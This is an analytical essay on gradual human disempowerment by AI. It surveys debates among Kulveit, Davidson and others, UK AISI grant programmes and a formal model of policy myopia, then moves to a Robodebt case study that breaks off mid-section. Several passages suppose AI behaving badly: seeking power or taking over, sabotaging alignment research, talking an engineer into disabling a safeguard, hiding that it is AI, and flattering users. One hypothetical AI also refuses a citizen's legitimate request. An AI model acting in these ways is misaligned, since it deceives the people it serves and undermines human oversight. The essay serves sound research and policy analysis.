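Most governments raise much of their money by taxing people's work, either directly or through what workers spend, so they gain when their citizens are healthy, educated and willing to work. Suppose a government collects 60 units a year from wages, and spending 5 on schools raises that revenue by 10%. The schools bring in another 6, so the government gains money even if it doesn't care about children's welfare.

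Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government still collects 100 but only 10 of it from wages. The same schools bring in 1 and cost 5. A government that cares only about money will not build them, though one that cares about children still may. The government has lost one of its reasons to govern well, even though the law and people's right to vote have not changed.

States also need people as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders, resign or leak documents. If AI took over these jobs, that check would weaken. A general strike today deprives a government of revenue and services within days, but a government that ran on AI could wait for the strikers to give up. Citizens would still have elections, but they would have less leverage if a government postponed one. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that officials will rely on AI to write and interpret the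 law, until human decisions look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

Rentier states are the nearest real precedent. Their rulers can pay for an army with oil revenue, so they have less need to bargain with taxpayers about how to govern. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its history can't show what would happen in a state that didn't. It does suggest that democratic institutions are more likely to last if people build them before the money arrives.

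### Whose wishes an aligned AI would follow

The bank's lending software in the earlier example could be perfectly aligned in Christiano's sense, because it tries to do what the bank wants, even though the customers it refuses have nobody to appeal to. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to society as a whole. AI that does what its designers intend will pursue the goals that markets and governments reward, and the designers may have little choice about those goals. A company that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose business to one that does not.

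The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a bleaker view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects humans to lose control by default, even if developers succeed in aligning AI to a given user and developer, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power. He thinks humans would then be unlikely to survive for long.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the paper. Davidson accepts that competition could take power from people even if no AI system sought it, but he thinks the most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with a great deal of power. He can imagine everyone losing power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He offers no calculation for this guess, spent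 a couple of days on the paper, and describes his notes as very rough.

Davidson cannot see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power while the AI systems obeyed them. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of an institution is often closer to being its servant, and that he expected an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests. He gave the example of the United States government. If its AI served the state in general, officials would merely approve decisions that nobody had really made. If its AI served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

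Kulveit also pointed to the United Kingdom, where much happens in the name of a king who decides very little. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after he defied Parliament, and James II lost his throne. The commenter thought this history looked more like AI violently taking over some countries and others then surrendering peacefully. The commenter saw a gentler parallel in the aristocrats who read Voltaire and sincerely came to believe they should give up some of their privileges.

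Davidson identified a weakness in Kulveit's account by asking why leaders would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. The account fits large organisations in which a chief executive who stops pursuing growth will soon lose the job, but it fits less well where a founder or ruler controls the AI directly and nobody can dismiss them.

### Asking AI for advice

In the LessWrong comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, one sceptic thought that wise and honest AI advisers would prevent most of the trouble, because people could ask them whether a proposed change would cost them their power. On this view, if the AI warned that a way of running a government would leave everyone powerless, people would choose another. Shareholders would ask before reorganising a company, because they do not want to lose control of it. A few organisations might escape human control anyway, but the rest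 of society, with good advice of its own, could use the courts to contain them. The sceptic accepted that many people might be misled, but thought that powerful people would ask for advice before their own organisations could deceive them.

A defender of the paper questioned who would do the asking, and imagined a citizen who gets an honest warning from an AI but can't act on it. The AI politely tells the citizen that the government needs massive reform. It then says it can't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are supervising the conversation, and it offers mental health advice instead.

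Another defender expected competition to leave no time for advice, because a company that waited weeks for its directors to think would fall behind rivals whose AI could simulate the meeting in seconds. The sceptic replied that the directors could leave every decision to an AI that represented them, as long as they kept control of the profits.

Companies may also have little reason to supply this kind of adviser. One participant, trying to reconstruct the paper's reasoning, suggested that commercial pressure might produce AI that excels at most tasks but is poor at noticing slow institutional trouble. Davidson raised a similar possibility when he tried to build the best case for the view he was criticising. AI companies might stop selling models that are truthful about the dangers of AI, because the answers make the companies look bad, and customers might prefer models that flatter them.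 Executives could end up believing what their own models tell them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. The companies' own employees would also want honest models for themselves.

Even when people can get honest advice, its value depends on their power to act on it. A shareholder can respond to a warning by voting, but a bank customer who learns why the software refused a loan cannot overturn the decision.

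### When handing over decisions is an improvement

Davidson also objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might govern better. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make important decisions, and warns that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

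Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction in 1954, and that much research since then has found statistical methods better in some domains. Collins has argued for giving more decisions to AI for this reason, but he worries that competition between companies and between states could keep shifting decisions to AI until people have no part in them at all.

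Research of this kind compares predictions with results, such as whether a patient recovered or a borrower repaid a loan. It can't score a decision about how much privacy to give up for security in the same way, because people disagree about what would count as a good result. Delegation is also much safer when people can reverse it. A hospital that lets software read its scans can return to radiologists if the software gets worse, provided it still employs some. Davidson's case is persuasive for decisions that people can check and take back, but it requires far more trust in the AI once they can no longer do so.

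### The cost of staying in charge

People might want to keep control and still lose it because keeping it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one defender of the paper illustrated this with two groups that compete with the help of AI, where only the group with more power at the end of the week survives. Group A asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Group B asks for as much power as it can have while its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that Group A would survive, but that its people would no longer control it.

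The sceptic thought this exaggerated the cost. B's AI could seek power exactly as A's does and let B's people decide in the long run how to use it. Keeping them alive would cost very little, since the sceptic estimated that feeding everyone in the world takes about 1% of global output. Another participant called food a low bar, because keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take roughly all of current output, though output would also be growing.

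The sceptic then estimated what B would lose if nobody had yet solved alignment. The estimate assumed that B was equally likely to start the race anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that B would stop for a month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than a month, which it has in one case out of three, so it wins with an AI it controls in one case out of six. If alignment were already solved, its chance would be about one in two. The delay hurts B's chances, but it happens only once.

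It matters whether the cost occurs only once, because a small continuing cost eventually does more damage than a large initial one. Suppose, using invented figures, that A and B begin with equal resources. If B gives up a tenth of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47% of the total indefinitely. If B instead gives up nothing at the start but grows by 8% a year while A grows by 10%, B's share falls to 29% after 50 years and 14% after 100.

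One of the paper's co-authors, replying to Davidson under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expected severe trade-offs between safety and performance. Competition could then prevent people from using a known solution to alignment. The defender who proposed the two groups gave a related example. An obedient AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that will beat a rival but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner accepts. If owners accepted seven such offers in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be slightly below half. Every aligned AI in the chain would have described the risk honestly and followed instructions.

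Davidson expects the leading countries and companies to cooperate before that point, because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and aligned AI could help them negotiate. The co-author answered that there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards, and each one who did so would put pressure on the others.

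Alignment research can reduce the competitive disadvantage B faces from keeping its people in charge. Law can remove that disadvantage, however large, by requiring A to keep its people in charge too. Such a rule would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

### Power in a few hands

The future that Davidson considers more likely would still be bad for most people. He reasons that people would still own companies, buildings and machines even if no human earned a wage. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners. If AI systems were paid, their wages might barely cover the computers they run on, because more computers would mean more competing AI workers. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Humanity as a whole would stay rich, but a small minority would own most of the wealth.

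In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that property is secure only while the state enforces the owner's rights, so people who live on investments or benefits depend on the state more than workers do. A commenter answering on his behalf said that someone who loses their savings can still live on wages, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. On that view, the rules favour the few people allowed to invest, which supports Davidson's prediction.

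The two also disagreed about culture. Davidson thought that people with money would decide what culture AI produced, because they would pay for it. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want, citing anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money that influence a billionaire's opinions. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But the commenter who had spoken for Kulveit pointed out that owners already publish clickbait when it pays, so human ownership may not protect the audience.

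For an ordinary worker, the two predictions may be hard to tell apart. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that investors would choose a company with ten AI workers over one with a person and five AI workers if both workforces cost $10,000 a month. The sceptic did not deny that everyone might soon be out of work, but argued that some people would keep control and could cheaply support the rest. The sceptic also said that a typical person should not find this reassuring. The other participant doubted that the arrangement would last, because a country that spent nothing on support might outcompete one that provided it.

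Wider ownership of AI companies would therefore help under either prediction. The predictions differ more over which other safeguards are needed. If a few people are likely to hold on to power, citizens need limits on what those people may order AI to do. Those limits will achieve less if everyone is losing control of institutions, because the institutions' leaders are not really making the decisions.

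### Whether slow problems can wait

Davidson also argues that gradual disempowerment is a low priority because people could respond to it better once it begins than they could today. It would unfold in the open, so people could study it as it began. They would have more powerful AI to help them, and if everyone was losing power, everyone would have a reason to act. By contrast, people have to prepare for an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup in advance, because it may be too late to respond by the time it becomes apparent, and whoever is behind it will fight back.

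Like Shulman, Davidson doubts that partly aligned AI, which does not seek power but fails to represent human interests, would stay that way for long. Developers could put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these researchers sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Davidson admits that AI might remain partly aligned anyway, for instance because aligning it gets harder as it grows more intelligent.

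The argument for waiting assumes that people will still be able to respond when the evidence becomes convincing. The example of the tax-dependent state gives a reason to doubt this. Workers can demand rights now because a strike costs their employers and their government money. Once AI has replaced them, they will have stronger evidence that they are losing influence but less ability to respond, even if everyone has an incentive to act.

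People may also disagree for years about whether anything is wrong. In Davidson's own scenario for the slow failure, a minority understands the danger, but others take its warnings as attacks on their status and ignore careful studies that support them. Christiano conceded to Shulman that the slow phase might last only about a year, which would leave even less time for a new programme to produce results.

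The disagreement about timing is narrower than it seems. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson told one of the paper's co-authors that the problem would deserve attention while it was happening. The co-author believes it is already happening and cites the race between AI developers.

Waiting is reasonable for measures that a government can introduce quickly while it still answers to voters, such as a higher tax on AI companies. It is riskier for measures that people can secure only while others need their work, such as a legal right to a share of the profits from AI. Waiting also risks losing human expertise. A government that has replaced its tax inspectors with software cannot quickly train new ones to check that software.

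### What "aligned" would have to mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In his comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit used it to mean, roughly, AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". He thought gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI. He agreed that it would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson found the clarification useful but still disagreed. He would worry much less about a danger that came only from AI meeting Kulveit's modest standard than about AI that seeks power.

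If "aligned" means obedient to an operator, institutions have to protect everyone who is not the operator. For example, they must decide what a bank may tell its software to do and give customers a way to challenge the result. Institutions also have to replace the incentives that disappear when the economy stops needing workers. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and legally require people to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new government decision each year. This would reduce their dependence on the state but not end it, because courts would still have to protect the investments.

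An AI loyal to each citizen would give the bank's customer a skilled representative to write the appeal. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing AI delegates that can represent people and keep up with competition, and Davidson thinks an AI that represented each person's political interests could solve many oversight problems. The delegates would still need a tribunal to hear them and a right to see the bank's records. Governments would have to ensure that poor customers had delegates as good as the bank's own. Even with excellent delegates, people would still need common rules, because each delegate might correctly advise its client to buy from the cheapest automated company, and together these purchases would put all the clients out of work.

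If "aligned" means good for humanity, the AI would refuse to run the bank in a way that harmed its customers, and by Kulveit's account gradual disempowerment should not occur. Institutions would then have to settle what "good for humanity" requires, which people disagree about, and establish that a particular AI meets that standard before relying on it. The defender who proposed the two competing groups expected thorough proof of alignment to be extremely costly, and expected developers who skipped it to move ahead of those who waited. A law could require all developers to provide the proof. People would also need to keep the power to overrule the AI in case the proof was wrong, even though an AI that really was better than they are might sometimes be right to object.

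## Separate research programmes in practice

If institutions have to protect people from AI systems that work exactly as their operators wish, researchers need to study those institutions. They can often test a model for dangerous abilities within days and repeat the test on the next model, but they need years of records on a tax office's staff, budget and decisions to find out whether people are losing influence over it.

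### Four families of work

*Gradual Disempowerment* divides this research into four areas, starting with measurement. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues would measure AI's share of gross domestic product separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI produces and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, one indicator is the complexity of legislation, a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law.

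A rise in any of these figures could be harmless. A tax office that lets AI draft its letters might give its staff more time for difficult cases, or it might stop employing anyone who understands them. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research question. They also admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

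The second family of measures limits AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable the AI use a rule prevents, the more people gain by evading it. For example, a bank that must have a person approve every loan could hire someone to approve 400 a day without reviewing them.

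The third family strengthens human influence, for instance through faster and more representative democratic procedures or conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. But giving individuals more power may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural shifts.

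They call the fourth family "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and agency in a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems. It is the least developed of the four, and they concede that nobody yet has a compelling picture of what such a society would look like. Without that picture, researchers can't tell whether a given society is getting closer to the goal, but they can start on the other three families now.

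### Douglas's list of projects

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's co-authors, published a list of smaller projects. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. Several are historical, such as how the printing press or recommendation algorithms shifted power between groups. Others examine common assumptions in economic models. For example, if people expect to live on their investments after AI takes their jobs, it matters when property rights have broken down in the past and what keeps them stable now.

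Douglas also wants benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, which would give developers a target other than replacing the person. He asks for indicators that governments could act on, but notes that governments may have their own reasons to reduce people's influence. He proposes simulating hundreds of interacting AI agents to see which ideas spread among them and whether the group can escape a bad but stable arrangement.

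The list is broad and deliberately short on detail. Most of its items are questions, and someone still has to turn them into studies.

### A model of policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, March 2026) is one attempt to formally model how a government might lose the ability to overrule its AI systems. "Policy myopia" is the habit of focusing on visible crises and neglecting less visible long-term risks. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

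Sahoo's argument starts with AI systems that rank information by how much attention it attracts. Officials see a stream of emergencies and move money and staff away from prevention. An economist who could have forecast the next crisis gets tired of interruptions and leaves. The remaining staff seem slow compared with the AI, so the government delegates more decisions to it, and their skills fade from disuse. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI's recommendations, and it keeps pursuing the values of the year it was built.

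The central equation tracks human capacity, C, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what the AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates without human deliberation. U is 1 if its own capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates half its decisions and keeps using its own capacity loses 4% of that capacity a year and has 48% left after 18 years. One that delegates everything and leaves its capacity unused loses 17% a year and has less than 4% left after the same period. A second relation makes delegation rise as public alarm grows and as capacity falls, so losing capacity leads to more delegation and further loss.

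In Sahoo's model, capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if the loss is slower and 8 to 12 if it is faster. Public registers of challenges to AI decisions, combined with a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, delay this point to between 25 and 35 years according to the text, though the chart gives 25 years, plus or minus four. Protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38 years. Capacity recovers only with a full package, which adds decisions reserved for human deliberation, public forums on values, and barriers between economic and political power.

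These results depend heavily on the form of the equation. Each term either reduces capacity or leaves it unchanged, and none represents hiring or training. The equation as printed therefore cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full package. Its form also explains why the threshold appears under every set of rates, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the finding is robust. Jedlička complained that gradual scenarios leave out the forces that would slow the process down, and this equation does leave them out. Suppose that capacity starts at 100 and training adds 5 points a year, an invented figure. Even with total delegation and disuse, capacity then levels off at about 29. We would need evidence to tell whether that is enough to recover from.

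The rates are also poorly supported. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, forgetting and related subjects, but some of the citations are surprising. Sahoo supports the claim that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice with an article whose title says that verbal short-term memory does not decay over time. Sahoo first converts monthly losses of this kind into 8% to 12% a year, then two paragraphs later into 60% to 95% a year. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year.

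Sahoo checks the model against the US federal budget. Spending on prevention, in constant dollars, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo reports this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. That would put the total at around $175 billion, but the federal government spends trillions, so the percentages must refer to something much smaller. AI also had little part in setting budgets for most of the period. If the dollar figures are right, they show that crises may crowd out prevention in ordinary politics, but they don't establish whether AI makes this worse.

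A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption matters most. For example, a government could use it to estimate how much training would offset a given rate of loss, if researchers knew the rate. It cannot establish that real institutions behave as the equation describes. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that the work relies on one country, and adds that a model of smooth decline cannot represent institutions that collapse suddenly. The simulation therefore can't help decide whether slow decline and sudden collapse need separate treatment.

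### Results that would count against the theory

Better data would help only if researchers said in advance which results would count against the theory. Three of the proposals could become tests of this kind. The example designs below do not come from Kulveit or Douglas.

The first test would use tax data to check the theory's prediction that a government which depends less on its citizens' work will invest less in them. Researchers could measure the share of each government's revenue that comes from wages and consumer spending, then compare it with later spending on schools and health and later changes in civil liberties. Budget records go back decades in many countries, and oil discoveries offer a rough natural experiment because geology determines where the oil is. If schools and freedoms generally survived a large fall in that share, even in countries without an established democracy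 like Norway's, the theory would lose its main precedent. It could still be true of AI, since oil states need human soldiers and clerks whom AI might replace, but its supporters would have to find other evidence.

Another test is whether officials can still correct the AI. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge its recommendations, and treats a decline as a sign of lost capacity. But challenges would also decline if the AI made fewer mistakes. An agency could separate the two explanations by planting, say, 50 wrong recommendations in its files each year, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching the public, and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch 40 in the first year and 20 in the fifth, their ability to check the AI has probably fallen, whether or not the AI has improved. If they still catch 40 after five years of heavy use, that counts against the claim that delegation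 erodes skill. Offices that adopted the software later would provide a comparison.

Douglas's simulations suggest a third test. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto for studying groups of AI agents, adopts a standard from the social scientist Joshua Epstein, who held that explaining how a collective pattern emerges requires producing it in a simulation. Doing so shows that certain rules are enough to produce the pattern, though other rules might produce it too. *Agentic Microphysics* therefore also calls for researchers to vary the rules and compare the results with observations of real systems.

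To test whether a culture carried by AI would drift away from human interests, researchers could run a simulation in which several hundred agents exchange ideas, and record which ideas spread. People would rate the ideas for accuracy and usefulness. The results would count against the theory if useful ideas consistently spread further than harmful ones, or if the agents dropped the harmful ones on their own.

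The agents' training would also affect their behaviour. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) recommends benchmarks that separate the effect of the situation from what a model has already learned. In this test, researchers could replace one company's model with another's and run the simulation again. If the harmful pattern disappeared, the first model would probably be the source, and its developer could try to fix it. If the pattern persisted across models, a rule about how agents interact might be necessary.

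### Two British grant programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run one grant programme on AI's effects across society and another on alignment. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) announced the first. It said that the institute had so far concentrated on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm, but that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate.

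UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* distinguishes this programme from the institute's other work by its focus on the broader risks of using AI in society, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". For example, a capability test might show that a model can help with a cyberattack, while systemic safety research would examine how vulnerable a power station is to such an attack and how to protect it. Eligible topics included misinformation, changes in the labour market and infrastructure for AI agents.

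The second programme, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two questions for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

The figures for the systemic programme come from Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* and UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Those for the Alignment Project come from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

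| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £4 million at first, due to rise to £8.5 million | Over £15 million at launch, later £27 million |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, with exceptions |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Projects funded | 20 | 60 in the first announcement |
| Usual length | About 12 months | 6 to 24 months |
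| Lead applicants | Based in the UK | Worldwide |

The average alignment grant is about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic one. The gap does not show which danger the government considers greater, because much of the alignment money comes from a coalition of other governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the programme also focused on areas that its organisers thought the AI safety community underrated, rather than trying to cover the field evenly.

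The institute separated research on the model from research on its surroundings, and both programmes cover gradual and sudden failures. One systemic project, at the Alan Turing Institute, studies AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents, when public disorder could break out quickly. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is helping to lead another on high-hazard environments. Other systemic projects study slower changes, such as the effect of automation on operators' skills. The Alignment Project accepted proposals on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, which might do most of its harm over months or years.

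The two programmes also overlap. The systemic programme funded *AI and Hard Choices*, a project by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford, although improving how an AI system makes decisions could also count as alignment. The Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who plan to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems already in use. UK AISI welcomed governance studies that fitted its alignment priorities, and encouraged unsuccessful applicants from the systemic programme to apply to the Alignment Project.

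The systemic programme leaves a gap, however. Kulveit's second family of work concerns where society should use less AI, and none of the programme's 20 project titles mentions limits of that kind. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI, and that the grants would support this by building public trust. A programme that exists partly to speed up adoption may not attract people who want to study limits on it.

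Neither programme has yet produced results that would allow a comparison. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the 20 systemic projects as still being delivered. It mentions no second phase, although the 2024 call promised to invite larger bids. The alignment awards date from February 2026, so many of those projects should still be running. The February announcement promised another round in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

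### Work that serves both programmes

Research on groups of AI agents is the clearest case of overlap. Three of the systemic grants study how agents cooperate or compete, including one at the University of Leeds on agents in telecommunications networks. In alignment research, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for incentives that would steer strategic agents towards desirable outcomes. Pricing agents that learned to collude might overcharge customers for years, while agents that manage a phone network might bring it down in minutes. Researchers could study both kinds of failure with the same simulated environments and records of messages between agents.

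Persuasion also matters to both gradual and sudden failures. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for tests of how well advanced models can affect people's emotions, write persuasively or invent new ideologies, and for closer monitoring of their influence on users. A model that can talk an engineer into switching off a safeguard is dangerous within a single conversation, while one that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people may be dangerous only over years. Researchers could measure the first ability in an afternoon in a laboratory. To measure the second, they would need to follow the same people for months, but they could start with the same models and many of the same questions.

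In June 2026, UK AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. A system that conceals this could help a fraudster in a single phone call, and over a longer period it could keep people from noticing how much of their advice and company comes from machines.

Human supervision is a third shared subject. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers how to reduce errors caused by reviewers' biases and limited attention. The planted-error test would check for a similar weakness in a government office. Learning why tired reviewers approve wrong answers could improve both how models are trained and how their decisions are checked.

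### Whether to separate the research

One argument for separate programmes is that gradual and sudden failures require different expertise. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists economics, political science, sociology and anthropology among the fields needed for its research. A review panel qualified to judge a proposal on machine-learning training methods might struggle with one on the history of taxation, and vice versa.

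Time is a stronger reason, because nobody can rerun ten years of a welfare agency's work. A 12-month grant could pay for the first round of the planted-error test but not the fifth, which is the one that would show a decline. Such work also has to begin early, because researchers need to know how well officials caught mistakes before they came to rely on AI, and they can't recover that baseline once every office uses the software.

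However, few people do this research, and some of them already work in both fields. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, part of an online survey of alignment research, lists Kulveit among those who study interacting AI systems. Separate programmes could end up competing for the same researchers or paying twice for the same simulation software. They could also divide access to computing resources. UK AISI offers alignment researchers cloud computing and credits for using AI models, and someone simulating a market of agents would need these just as much.

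Some problems would also be hard for either programme to diagnose alone. Suppose the bank's staff stop catching bad loan decisions. The reviewers may have become careless, or the software may have learned to write convincing excuses. A sociologist who can only observe the office may be unable to tell which, and so may an engineer who can only test the software. The remedy depends on the cause, since careless reviewers may need more time or training, while misleading software needs correction by its developer.

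Governments face a similar problem with large policies. Douglas's example is moving advanced AI development into a single nationalised laboratory. He guesses that this would reduce the pressure to race, and so the risk of misalignment, but might make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to the state. Researchers who studied only misalignment could recommend the policy, and those who studied only citizens' influence could reject it, without either group comparing the gain with the loss.

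The argument from time justifies a separate budget for long-term measurement, with its own reviewers and grants that last longer than two years. It doesn't justify separate work on persuasion, supervision or groups of agents, because the experiments in those areas overlap so much. There, a funder could ask for results at more than one time scale. For instance, a team that simulated a market of AI agents could report what happened in the first hour and what had changed after a simulated year.

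## Robodebt: a gradual failure of automated government

Research on slow institutional failure needs long records, and a public inquiry has already collected them for Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to recover welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023.

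### How the scheme worked

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on it. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits through an agency called Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind them. The tax office separately held employers' figures of each person's earnings.

Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces. They chose files where an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that did not settle it, required employers to provide details of what they had paid.

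Robodebt instead used the tax office's figure as the main evidence of someone's income. The software divided it evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person seemed to have reported too little, the software sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures by a deadline. If they did not reply, or could not prove the averaged amounts wrong, the software treated those amounts as correct and demanded repayment. The government could deduct the money from later benefits or take it from tax refunds and bank accounts.

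Recipients therefore had to disprove debts the department had not proved. Some reviews went back to 2010, and Murphy noted that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

Robodebt's software applied fixed rules written by people and did not use machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the system "extremely rigid", because its rules would stay in place until a person changed them. The scheme is therefore good evidence of how a government can treat a machine's output, though it offers little evidence of how advanced AI behaves.

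### Why averaging created false debts

Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman earns $2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights and assigns her $1,000 in each. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above $100.

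| Each fortnight on benefits | Her real position | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income above the free allowance | $0 | $900 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |

She reported her income truthfully and received the correct $500 a fortnight, so she owes nothing. But the scheme calculates that she should have received $50 a fortnight, which gives her a debt of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights.

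Accurate employment dates could have prevented this error. Murphy describes the software as spreading income over the relevant period of employment, so if the record had shown that the job ended in December, the software would have assigned the $26,000 to the first half of the year. But even with correct dates, it would still have produced a false debt for a casual worker who remained employed all year but got shifts only until December.

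A man who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits from January to June and reported no income really would owe $5,850. His annual total is the same as the casual worker's, so no calculation that uses only the total and the dates of employment can distinguish the two cases. Students also have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation that the academic year and the tax year differ.

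Some recipients had been overpaid. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a later judgment in the same case, describes a group of people who, on recalculation, owed at least as much as the government had taken from them. Averaging could also be legitimate when other evidence showed that someone's income was steady. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, explains that officials had previously used averaging rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

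Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gives a much lower reported error rate of 20%, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week. The two rates probably measure different things, since the first includes any difference in the amount and the second seems to include only people who owed nothing.

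### The loss of human review

The scheme sent 20,000 notices a week, contacting as many people as staff had previously reviewed in a year. The plan that ministers received in 2015 projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about $1 billion. At the old rate, those reviews would have taken more than 43 years.

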